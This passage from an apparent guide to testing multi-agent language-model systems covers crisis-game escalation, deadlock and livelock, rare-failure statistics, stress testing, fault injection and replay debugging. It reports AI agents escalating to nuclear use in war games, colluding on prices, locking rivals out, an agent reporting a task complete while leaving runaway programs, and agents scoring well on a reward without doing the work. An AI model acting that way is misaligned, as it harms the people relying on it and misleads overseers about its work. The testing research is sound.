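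Yet the rules didn't make escalation inevitable. In one scenario GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear warnings, although one was slowly losing territory. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Still, a tester who tried only games without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how often this model uses tactical nuclear weapons when it faces one.

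Prompts can have a large effect too. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the 2024 experiment with one small model, Mistral 7B. When they asked each nation to write down ways to reduce tension before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by 48%. Severity still rose over the 14 days in both cases. With only ten runs for each setting, the exact percentages are uncertain.

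Some dramatic phrases have little effect, however. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. This raised the rate of nuclear threats and attacks by at most 8 percentage points. The rate varied more with the country the model was advising, averaging 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea.

Models may also escalate because of the text they were trained on. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. If this explanation is right, models that escalate in these games may not do so on subjects where people have written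 more about compromise. But the coding agents also escalated, even though their task didn't mention war or winning.

The crisis games are therefore better evidence that agents can escalate than of how often they would in ordinary work. A tester should take the scoring from the agents' real job, where damage to a shared program usually hurts everyone, and then rerun the test with different scoring. If the agents escalate only when the scoring rewards it, the remedy is to change the incentives, but if they escalate even when everyone loses by it, the problem is how they respond to each other.

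### Will better models outgrow it?

The migration experiment gives some grounds for optimism. Newer models generally settled more conflicts, and did so faster, than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspects that the older models did badly because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. A model that is better at this should realize sooner that its rival is just another agent with instructions, and that the fight could go on forever. On this view, escalation is partly a mistake that better reasoning will correct.

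The opposing view is that skill and restraint develop separately. The Mythos models were good at ending conflicts, but they were also good at winning them, and often locked the other agents out first. A more capable agent can do more harm before it decides to stop. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't follow automatically from intelligence, or from each agent behaving well on its own.

Several results from the crisis studies support this second view. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes described the danger of a spiral accurately and then escalated anyway, arguing that backing down would look weak. It won more games than either rival. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices. Model size did not predict restraint in Touchent's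 test either. When the country was losing, the smallest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, launched in 10% of English runs and the largest, Opus 4.6, in 90%. When the two sides were level, Haiku launched in 33% and Opus in none.

An older comparison suggests that training strongly affects escalation. Rivera and colleagues included a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks, while the trained version made none. The untrained version also saw a shorter history and was worse at following the rules, but the gap is hard to explain by a difference in intelligence alone.

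On balance, the evidence suggests that a model's ability and its calmness are separate, although they can improve together. Mythos 5's 98% doesn't settle the question, because a new model usually differs from the last one in both ability and training. A developer could learn more by giving one base model two kinds of training and running both versions through the same conflict. Other testers can at least repeat the reply test with each new release instead of assuming that a stronger model is calmer.

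### Changing one condition at a time

If two agents escalate, the tester can rerun the same conflict with one change and see whether it stops:

- Tell the agents about each other from the start, including what each has to do. If the conflict disappears, the agents had mistaken one another for attackers or faults.
- Give them a channel for messages. If this helps and the information alone did not, they needed to negotiate.
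- Let them call a human, who answers as slowly as a real one would. The tester should check whether they call before or after the first harmful action.
- Make one agent conciliatory, for example by instructing it to undo its last harmful action and propose a compromise. If the other agent calms down, each was reacting to the other. If it keeps attacking, its own goal is driving it.
- Give all the agents the same goal. If coding agents with the same target language still fight, incompatible instructions are not the only cause.

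Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, made changes of this kind in a very simple game. Two agents choose in each round to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Attacking a peaceful opponent is the best outcome for the attacker, but both agents do better in peace than when both attack. Four models played 20 games under each condition:

| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
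|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages, unknown length | 65% |
| With public messages | 42.5% |
| With three agents | 81.3% |
| With a known last round | 100% |

The message channel may have reduced attacks before any agent had read a message. Agents could read messages only in the round after they were sent, yet almost every attack came in the first round, both with and without the channel. Knowing that they would be able to talk, or the different wording of the instructions, was apparently enough to make some agents hold back. A tester who adds a channel should therefore also try a version in which the agents expect messages but never receive any.

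In the experiment in the last row, Chupilkin ended every game after ten rounds at most and varied only whether the agents knew this. A tester who tells the agents when a run will stop could therefore cause the conflict that the test is meant to detect.

Messages also made agents steadier in other games. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open models played four classic games for ten rounds each. Without messages, agents switched between their two actions 63.8% of the time. When each could send one non-binding sentence before every move, this fell to 18.9%, and both players chose the cooperative action more often. Most of the improvement came from two of the four models, which had been switching in almost every round. In 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, messages made the agents less steady. Messages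 can also help agents collude, as they did in the pricing games, so testers should check what agents use them for.

Making one agent conciliatory can put that agent at a disadvantage, which the arithmetic of the reply test leaves out. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of those games against other models. A conciliatory agent may calm a counterpart that is reacting to provocation but encourage one that is looking for an advantage. The tester should run it against both kinds and score the outcome for its own user as well as for the group.

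## Testing for deadlock and stalled work

Agents that avoid conflict can still get stuck if each waits for another to go first. Suppose two coding agents share a file and a test machine, and each needs both to finish its job. Agent A has locked the file and is waiting for the machine, while agent B has reserved the machine and is waiting for the file. This is a deadlock. In a livelock, agents keep acting but the work does not advance. For example, A and B might both notice the problem, give up what they hold, and take it back a second later. A test of one agent can't reveal either failure, because a lone agent has no other agent to wait for.

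### Four conditions and a circle of arrows

A deadlock requires four conditions at the same time:

- Mutual exclusion means that only one agent can use a resource at a time.
- Hold and wait means that agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- No preemption means that nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it.
- Circular wait means that the waiting agents form a circle, in which each needs something that the next one holds.

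Removing any one of these conditions prevents deadlock. The owners of A and B could make agents reserve the file and the machine together, cancel any reservation after ten minutes, or require everyone to lock the file before the machine. But an agent that reserves everything at once leaves the machine idle while it edits the file, and cancelling a reservation may waste half-finished work.

To detect a deadlock, the tester draws a wait-for graph, with an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs, and looks for a cycle. If A waits for B, B waits for C, and C is still working, there is no cycle, and the queue will clear when C finishes. If C starts waiting for B, B and C form a cycle, and A is stuck too, even though it is outside the cycle.

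A circle in the graph proves a deadlock only if each agent in it needs one particular thing. An agent that could use any of three identical machines may get one from someone outside the circle. The graph must also include every wait. Software records locks and queues automatically, but language-model agents also wait for replies and approvals. To capture these waits, a tester can add an arrow for every unanswered question and require agents to name what they are waiting for whenever they choose to wait.

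### Counting finished work

The arrows don't reveal a livelock, because the agents are busy and may not be waiting for anything. To detect one, the tester counts completed work, such as merged fixes or booked patients, and raises an alarm when the count hasn't risen for too long. The tester can base the time limit on healthy runs. If the longest gap between two completed jobs is normally four minutes, an alarm after twelve would be reasonable. The counter also catches deadlocks, but it doesn't show which agents are waiting for each other, so both checks are worth using.

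Each agent also needs its own counter, because the group's total can keep rising while one agent never gets what it needs. Computer scientists call this starvation. It happened to agent B in the GPU queue, when A and C kept moving each other to the front.

The counter should include only work that a user asked for. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes how a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted about an hour, until the agents shut down the scheduled tasks that kept it going. By then they had designed a protocol that nobody had requested for coordinating agents. A counter of messages or new files would have shown steady progress.

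The researchers set up this test after a false alarm. An owner had shut down Flux to stop what looked like an endless conversation, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Testers should therefore check the log for outside prompts before calling something a livelock.

Ash caused a longer-lasting problem when a researcher asked it to keep checking a file for changes and write the time of each check into the same file. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. A tester should look for programs still running before counting such a task as finished.

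### Five agents and five forks

The standard example of deadlock is the dining philosophers, a puzzle from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five agents sit around a table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs the forks on both sides to eat, and puts both down afterwards.

Each fork is either free or held by one of its two neighbours, so the five forks have 3^5 = 243 possible arrangements. In 32 of them, all the forks are taken. In 30 of those 32, at least one agent has both its forks and can eat. In the other two, the agents all hold their left forks or all hold their right forks, so each is waiting for a fork held by the next agent around the table.

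Only two of the 243 arrangements are deadlocks, but how often they occur depends on how the agents choose. When all five reach out at once and each tosses a coin to pick a side, the chance of an immediate deadlock is 2 in 32, or about 6%. When all five reach out at once and are copies of a program that always starts on the left, deadlock is certain.

Deadlock can't occur if the forks are numbered from 1 to 5 and every agent picks up the lower-numbered of its two forks first. In a deadlock, each agent would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one held by its neighbor. The numbers of the held forks would therefore have to rise at every step around the table and still return to the starting number, which is impossible.

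### Searching every state

With so few arrangements, a computer can check them all. This is called model checking. The tester writes down the rules of the protocol and replaces each agent with "any allowed action", so it doesn't matter how the real agents decide. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with all the forks free.
2. Find every arrangement that could come next, for every combination of actions that the rules allow.
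3. Do the same for each new arrangement, until no new ones appear.
4. Report any arrangement that no allowed action can change, along with the steps that led to it.

If the rules require agents to keep a fork until they have eaten, the search finds the two deadlocks. With the ordering rule added, it finishes without reaching either. Unlike any number of simulated runs, this proves that agents that obey the rules can't deadlock, however badly they choose.

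If agents may put a fork down before eating, neither arrangement is a deadlock, because any agent can let go. But the agents could all pick up their left forks, put them down and pick them up again forever, which is a livelock. A model checker can search for loops in which nobody eats, but it will always find one, because agents are allowed to do nothing. To rule out livelock, the tester has to make an assumption about the agents, such as that they don't wait forever when they could act. The proof then covers only agents that meet this assumption.

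The number of possible states also limits model checking. Ten agents and ten forks have 59,049 possible states, and twenty of each have about 3.5 billion. Real protocols add more because they also have to track messages and unfinished jobs. Model checkers can reduce the search, but the tester often has to simplify the protocol first, and the simplified version may leave out the detail that causes the failure.

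The proof also doesn't show that language-model agents will follow the protocol. In *TraceFix*, Xia (2026) had a language model write protocols for 48 tasks and repair the faults that a model checker found. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after at most four repairs. When agents carried out the verified protocols, 14.1% of runs still ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 31.1% for unverified ones. Verification helped most when the experiment included deliberate faults. Runs can fail even with a verified protocol because an agent can misread its instructions, skip a step or stop responding.

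Other methods have similar gaps. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) derives each agent's program from one overall plan in a way that rules out deadlock, but leaves to future work the case where a language model never answers. *Agentproof* (2026) checks diagrams of agents' workflows for steps with no way out, taking under a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 steps, but does not try to prove anything about the meaning of the models' output. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks messages while the agents are running, which is quicker than searching every state but less complete. It makes sense to check the protocol first, then run the real agents and include some that reply late or never.

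### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested how language models handle the puzzle. Five copies of a model acted simultaneously for up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. If two agents reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered one got it. An agent with both forks ate automatically. The instructions explained the danger of deadlock and asked for as many meals as possible, but the agents could not communicate.

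| Agents | Runs | Deadlock | 95% confidence interval | Group's meals per 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 30 | 13% | 5–30% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 14 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 59–88% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 4 |

The samples are small. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs and the random agents in 4 of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These models are also no longer the latest.

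A "deadlock" in this table may be temporary. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted any run in which every agent held one fork at the end of a step, even though any of them could have put it down in the next. They also counted runs that reached the time limit before every agent had eaten its target number of meals. This explains how Grok agents could eat more than the random agents while deadlocking about five times as often. Testers should report temporary blockages, permanent blockages and slow runs separately.

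The difference between waiting and true deadlock is even clearer in runs where agents acted one at a time. GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random agents never deadlocked, but Claude did in 60% of runs and Grok in 25%. The failed Claude runs had few circular waits. About 36% of the agents' actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini, and the runs reached the time limit.

The researchers then tried to fix the worst case, Gemini agents acting simultaneously:

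| Change | Deadlock | Group's meals per 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 4 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 17 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 16 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 4 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 18 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 8 |
| Ordering rule | 0% | 22 |

One round of messages probably didn't help because the agents all announced their plans at the same time and then had to act. With three rounds, they could change their plans after reading their neighbours' messages. They did what they had announced 76% of the time. The extra rounds required four to five times as many model calls, while the ordering rule needed only a paragraph of instructions.

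Most of the changes had only 20 runs each, so a 0% deadlock rate doesn't mean deadlock is impossible. If the true rate were 10%, 20 runs would still show no deadlocks about 12% of the time. The case for the ordering rule is stronger because, in addition to the test results, the rule makes deadlock logically impossible as long as the agents obey it. The researchers' version told even-numbered agents to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to pick up the left fork first, which makes both deadlocked arrangements unreachable.

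But the ordering rule produced the most unequal distribution of meals in the study. It makes two pairs of neighbours reach for the same fork first, and the lower-numbered agent wins every tie, so its neighbour may not get to eat. A tester who looked only at deadlocks and total meals would have missed the inequality.

Increasing the group from five agents to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 77% to 17%. At a larger table, more agents have to make the same choice to cause a deadlock. In the trading simulations, however, adding agents made the failure worse, so testers need to try both small and large groups.

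### A high score without a single meal

A combined score can hide stalled work. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, scored each run as

reward = D + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × variance − 0.1 × idleness.

D is 1 if the run ended without a deadlock and 0 otherwise. Throughput is the number of meals divided by the number of turns. Variance measures how unequal the agents' meal counts were, and idleness is the share of actions in which an agent chose to do nothing. The five agents had five turns each, in random order, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

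Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827, close to the best models, although its agents never ate. They avoided deadlock in 83.3% of runs and chose to do nothing in 6.2% of their actions, which gives a reward of 0.833 − 0.1 × 0.062. GPT-5.4's agents ate about 1.4 meals per run, but the model scored only 0.454 because they deadlocked in over half of their runs. In a smaller experiment, the software couldn't read any of a DeepSeek model's commands, so nothing happened and the model got a perfect 1.0.

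Fairness scores have the same weakness. In *DPBench*, Gemini agents whose instructions didn't mention a goal deadlocked in every run and ate nothing, yet received a perfect fairness score because they all had the same number of meals. Hasan and BusiReddyGari recommend reporting meals and deadlocks separately from the reward.

The flaw matters even more if a developer trains agents on such a reward, because the agents could earn most of it by leaving the forks alone. The researchers trained one model, Qwen3-14B, this way. Its average fell from 0.5 meals per run to 0.2, and its deadlock rate rose from 87% to 90%. These are small differences from a single training run, so they don't show whether the reward caused them.

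### Unclaimed jobs and endless negotiations

Work can also stall when no agent holds anything that the others need. Huang and colleagues gave three agents five rounds to claim the three steps of a project. Each agent could claim one step. When two of the steps paid much less than the third for the same amount of time, the project failed in all three runs, although the instructions required every step to be assigned. The agents left the poorly paid steps for somebody else. A wait-for graph built from locks would be empty here, but a count of claimed steps would reveal the problem. It would do the same for the many inactive agents in the larger budget teams.

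Negotiations can stall similarly. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had three agents plan a festival for communities with conflicting customs. One agent wanted a large performance at midday, while another insisted on complete silence then. A fourth agent summarised each round and scored the level of agreement from 0 to 10, with 8 counting as success. Over ten rounds, one of three runs occasionally reached 8, and the other two stayed near 5. In one run, the first agent offered to move its performance to 11:00, but the talks still didn't settle.

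The researchers then told the summarising agent to act as an arbitrator and suggest compromises. In all three runs, the score rose sharply within two or three rounds and then mostly stayed between 9 and 10. This is promising, but three runs per condition are few, and the agent that suggested the compromises also scored the agreement, so it may have favoured its own proposals. A better test would have each negotiating agent accept or reject the final plan, and a separate judge check the plan against each agent's instructions. Otherwise, an arbitrator could appear to succeed by declaring agreement while one community's essential demand remains unmet.

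### Driverless cars that block each other

Cars from different companies have no shared arbitrator. In October 2026, a bystander filmed three driverless taxis blocking one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab got caught between the companies' different ways of driving. The Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab reversed to make room, then moved back and forth several times without ending the standoff. The article notes that the cars can't negotiate with one another, whereas human drivers would use eye contact or a wave.

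The standoff had features of both deadlock and livelock. Each car occupied road space that another needed, as in deadlock, but the Cybercab could give up its space and repeatedly tried to, as in livelock. The evidence is a video and the account of the person who filmed it, so the cause is uncertain without the cars' own records. Herger (2026) suggests in *First Robotaxi Triell* that these cars learned to cope with human drivers and now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way.

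A single car's mistake, rather than an interaction failure, can also block a taxi. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a case from the following month that began when a Waymo turned into the wrong lane. A test of that car alone might have caught the mistake.

For the narrow street, a company could simulate its car against others that creep forward, reverse or wait, and measure how long they all take to get through. It could then test fixes, such as a pause of random length before each new attempt, or a call to a human operator after a minute without progress. Tests with only the company's own cars could miss the problem, because those cars may all follow the same rule about who backs up.

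## Finding rare failures, counting runs and tracing causes

A standoff like the one in Austin may happen only once in thousands of meetings between driverless cars, so a tester could simulate a hundred meetings and see nothing wrong. Suppose a failure has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

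(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a test produces no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about three divided by the number of runs, with 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Many published tests are much shorter. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' agent systems, added an evidence check to stop agents from blaming the wrong supplier in an official record. No agent made that mistake in 20 new episodes. This is good evidence of an improvement if the mistake used to be common, but it could still happen in as many as about one in seven episodes. The formula that Hasan and BusiReddyGari used for the dining philosophers gives a slightly more cautious limit of 16.1% after 20 clean runs, and 11.4% after 30.

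A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4,700 runs to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Testers should choose the number of runs in advance and count all of them, because a tester who discards each batch that contains a failure will eventually get a batch without one by luck.

The runs must also be varied. If a tester runs 74 scenarios 40 times each and sees no failure, the 2,960 clean runs cover only 74 different scenarios. By the same rule, up to 4% of similar scenarios could contain a failure that occurs every time.

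Running language-model agents many times takes a lot of tokens. Paliskara and colleagues report that one pass through MAMUBench's 74 scenarios, with teams of Opus 5 agents that can message each other, takes about 3.4 billion tokens. That is about 46 million per episode, so 3,000 episodes would take about 138 billion.

### Choosing which groups to run

The number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. Six kinds of agent can form 21 pairs, including pairs of the same kind, but 126 groups of four and 3,003 groups of ten. Testing each group of four 3,000 times would take 378,000 runs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing*, a short guide, describes comprehensive testing as infeasible beyond small numbers of agents.

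A tester can draw a new group for every run, choosing each kind of agent as often as they expect it to appear after release. If 3,000 such runs produce no failures, the average failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. But a particular group could fail much more often than average. If all 126 groups are equally likely, each gets only about 24 runs, so one of them could still fail about 12% of the time.

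The tester can also choose groups that cover many combinations at once. If the six kinds are A to F, the groups ABCD, ABEF and CDEF include every pair of different kinds. Adding AABB, CCDD and EEFF covers pairs of the same kind, so six groups cover all 21 pairs. A different set of six groups covers every combination of three different kinds: ABCD, ABCE, ABCF, ADEF, BDEF and CDEF. These groups are a good place to start, but they can miss failures because a fourth agent may suppress a problem among the other three.

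Testing agents only in pairs is not enough, because three bidders can cycle where any two would settle. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a more dangerous example, found in tests of prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. When two aircraft meet, their systems exchange messages so that they don't both go the same way. With three aircraft, each pair coordinates separately, and the results may be incompatible, such as A passing above B, B above C, and C above A. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In the simulated encounters, all three got conflicting messages, so none of them moved out of the way. The developers already knew this could happen, although it is very rare.

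### Searching for the likeliest failure

Lee and colleagues found these encounters with adaptive stress testing, a method that steers a simulation towards failure:

1. Build a simulator in which all the unpredictable events, such as a pilot's turns, come from a random-number generator and have known probabilities.
2. Let a search program choose the random numbers for one simulated flight.
3. Give the flight a score, which is higher for likelier events and for a closer approach to failure.
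4. Use the scores so far to choose the next flight, sometimes varying a promising one and sometimes trying something new.
5. After a set number of flights, report the one with the highest score, along with the random numbers needed to reproduce it.

The score for a flight with T steps is

score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T + final score,

where p₁ to p_T measure how likely the events at each step were. The final score is a fixed bonus if the flight ends in failure. Otherwise, it is minus the shortest distance between the aircraft, which tells the search program how close it came. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities, so the best-scoring failure is also the likeliest one found.

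Lee and colleagues defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found a failure for 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and for 25 of 100 with three. In a separate two-aircraft comparison, ordinary random sampling found no failures when given the same computing time as the search.

A tester who wants a failure rate has to draw runs at random from realistic conditions and count the failures. The 18% doesn't measure that rate, because the program made 2,000 attempts from each starting situation and steered them towards a collision. In nearly six million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had such failures about 1.7 times in 10,000, roughly a thousand times less often. The probability of the most likely path to failure isn't the failure rate either, because many other paths may also end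 in failure.

The same kind of search could be used on language-model agents. The program could choose message delays, the order in which agents act and when customers arrive, and the final score could use the longest period without finished work. But 2,000 attempts from one starting situation would take about 92 billion tokens at MAMUBench's rate. Reusing the same random numbers also wouldn't reproduce the models' answers. Searching with simplified agents first, as in the trading simulations, makes more sense.

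A variation on the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system, searching from 2,700 starting situations in each direction. They found cases where only ACAS X failed from 10 of these situations, and cases where only TCAS failed from 22. A tester could use this to find what a new version of an agent does worse than the old one, or to find scenarios where a group fails and its coordinator baseline doesn't.

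The choice of search program also affects the results. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and replaced the earlier search program with a neural network, which found failures that were more likely to occur and used less computing.

### Searching for varied failures

A search for the most likely failure may return many versions of the same one. Evolutionary search can find a wider range. The tester picks two features of a scenario, such as the number of agents and the scarcity of the resource they share, and draws a grid with one feature along each side. Each square holds the scenario with the worst result found so far for that combination. The program repeatedly takes a stored scenario, changes it slightly and runs it. If the new scenario's result is worse than that of the scenario in the matching square, the new one replaces it.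 The finished grid shows which combinations the group fails on.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) used this approach to look for weaknesses in trained players of simulated football. It compared the full method with a simpler one that kept the grid but generated every new scenario from scratch, and with another that had no grid. Testers should make the same comparison, because a random search may do just as well if failures are common.

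Language models can write scenarios too. Paliskara and colleagues used them to help create all 77 of their scenarios, varying the jobs, deadlines and budgets. Models can produce realistic stories that would be hard to get by changing numbers, but they may repeat the same few ideas. Sorting the scenarios into a grid would show which combinations are missing.

### Delaying and dropping messages

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present a tool that can delay, drop or shorten a message between two agents. They tried it on ChatDev, a group of agents that design, write and test software together. Delaying one message by a second made the whole job take 59.2 seconds longer on average.

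The median was 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs must have raised the average. Some of the slowdown may not come from the delay, because ChatDev's time on a job can vary from run to run. Comparing two sets of undisturbed runs would show how large a difference arises by chance.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran a much larger experiment, with more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks. They compared each faulty run with a clean run of the same task and tried three ways of organising the agents:

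- In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a last agent makes the decision.
- In the supervisor layout, one agent instructs the worker, checks the evidence and decides.
- In the layout with a second path, the worker in a chain also sends its evidence directly to the agent that decides.

For tasks on an administrative website, losing the final message with the evidence cut success to 0% in the chain and supervisor layouts. With the second path, success stayed between 94% and 100%, as one would expect, because that path carried the same evidence.

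Losing an earlier message, which brought data back from the website, did less damage because agents could often ask again. In the chain and supervisor layouts with a DeepSeek model, the worker received more data later in 82 of 110 such runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. All 28 runs in which the worker received no more data failed.

Incomplete messages may be more dangerous than missing ones because the failures they cause often go unnoticed. Every failure gave an immediate sign of trouble when the final message was lost altogether, but 76.2% gave none when part of it was missing. Some of these failures were mild, however. In one, the final answer was correct, and the run failed only because the supporting message lacked three required pieces of evidence. Testers should remove parts of messages as well as whole messages, and record separately whether the final answer was wrong.

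A tester who knows how common a fault is can use fault injection results to calculate an overall failure rate. Suppose a job fails 30% of the time when a certain message is lost and 0.1% of the time otherwise, and 1% of jobs lose the message. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.4%. The tester can measure the 30% with a few hundred deliberate faults instead of waiting for the message to get lost by accident.

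### Replaying a failure

The standard way to find a failure's cause, according to *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), is to rewind the run, edit one event and run the rest again. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who looked for causes by comparing cases that differ in only one respect.

For a group of agents, this involves five steps:

1. Save everything needed to restart the run, including each agent's conversation history, unread messages, the shared resources and the clock.
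2. Restart from just before the trouble began, change nothing, and count how often the failure returns.
3. Restart from the same point with one change, such as replacing one agent, closing one channel or delaying one message.
4. Let all the agents respond afresh from then on, because the recorded replies answered events that may no longer happen.
5. Repeat the changed run as often as the unchanged one, and compare the failure rates.

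The second step is easy to skip, but the comparison means little without it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the unchanged reruns a placebo. They studied single agents doing office work for an invented online shop. For each failed run, a second model chose one action to replace, and the original agent carried on from there five times. The score was

effect of the change = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

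Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The placebo made little difference here because Canale and Soulis had kept only failures that rarely went away by themselves. A placebo matters much more for the group food orders and bookings, where nearly half of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded when rerun unchanged. A useless change would have seemed to fix those episodes.

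Smaller effects take more reruns to detect. A tester would need about 46 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the 28-point gain that came from blocking checkout in those episodes. Detecting a drop in a failure rate from 2% to 1% with the same probability would take about 2,300 reruns of each.

Several changes may each prevent the same failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction turns a failed run into a success, and blames the agent that took it. This works well when one agent makes a mistake and others build on it. But a maximum price in either bookseller's program would have kept the price of the fly book from climbing indefinitely, so choosing the earlier step would be arbitrary. It is more useful to list every change that works and pick the one that is easiest to make and does the least harm elsewhere.

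Sometimes no single change stops a failure, so the tester should also try changes in pairs. In Anthropic's pricing game, for example, the agents matched prices through a public board after losing their private messages. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the credit among changes using the Shapley value, which averages each change's effect over every order in which a tester could make the changes. Suppose closing either of two channels alone doesn't stop the failure, but closing both does. Whichever channel the tester closes second gets all the credit, so each channel gets half when averaged over the two orders.

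### Reading the transcripts

Before replaying anything, the tester has to decide which agents, channels and messages to suspect. Transcripts are the best source of ideas, and a list of common failures makes transcripts easier to compare. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed such a list, called MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has 14 types of failure, including repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and checking work incorrectly. The researchers then applied it to 1,642 transcripts from seven systems.

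Three people who labelled transcripts with MAST reached an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. That is high, but they compared only 15 transcripts. A language model labelled most of the rest. Its agreement with people was 0.77, or 0.58 when its instructions contained no examples.

MAST also leaves out some failures between agents with different owners, because the systems it was based on had a shared workspace and a central program directing the work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found failures with no MAST equivalent, which arise only when agents serve different people or keep information private. Some MAST failure types, such as losing the conversation history, did not arise when each agent kept its own history.

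It helps to label successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate technical faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so repetition is a poor clue to why a run failed. Incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones, so it is a much better candidate for a replay.

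A tester can find the main kinds of failure without reading thousands of transcripts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types within 11 broader ones. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broader types and, on average, 21 of the detailed ones. Samples of 500 still missed about one detailed type. Poor sharing of information was among the rarest, so a tester interested in it should search for it directly.

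Language models can read far more transcripts than people can, but they are unreliable at finding causes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on failures from 127 systems. The best method named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. The models tested are now old, but a newer model's high score could be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif, cited by Canale and Soulis, found that always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time on existing tests.

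Judges may also disagree. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models given the same information and definitions can name different causes for the same failure. Testers should have people label a sample and check each judge against those labels.

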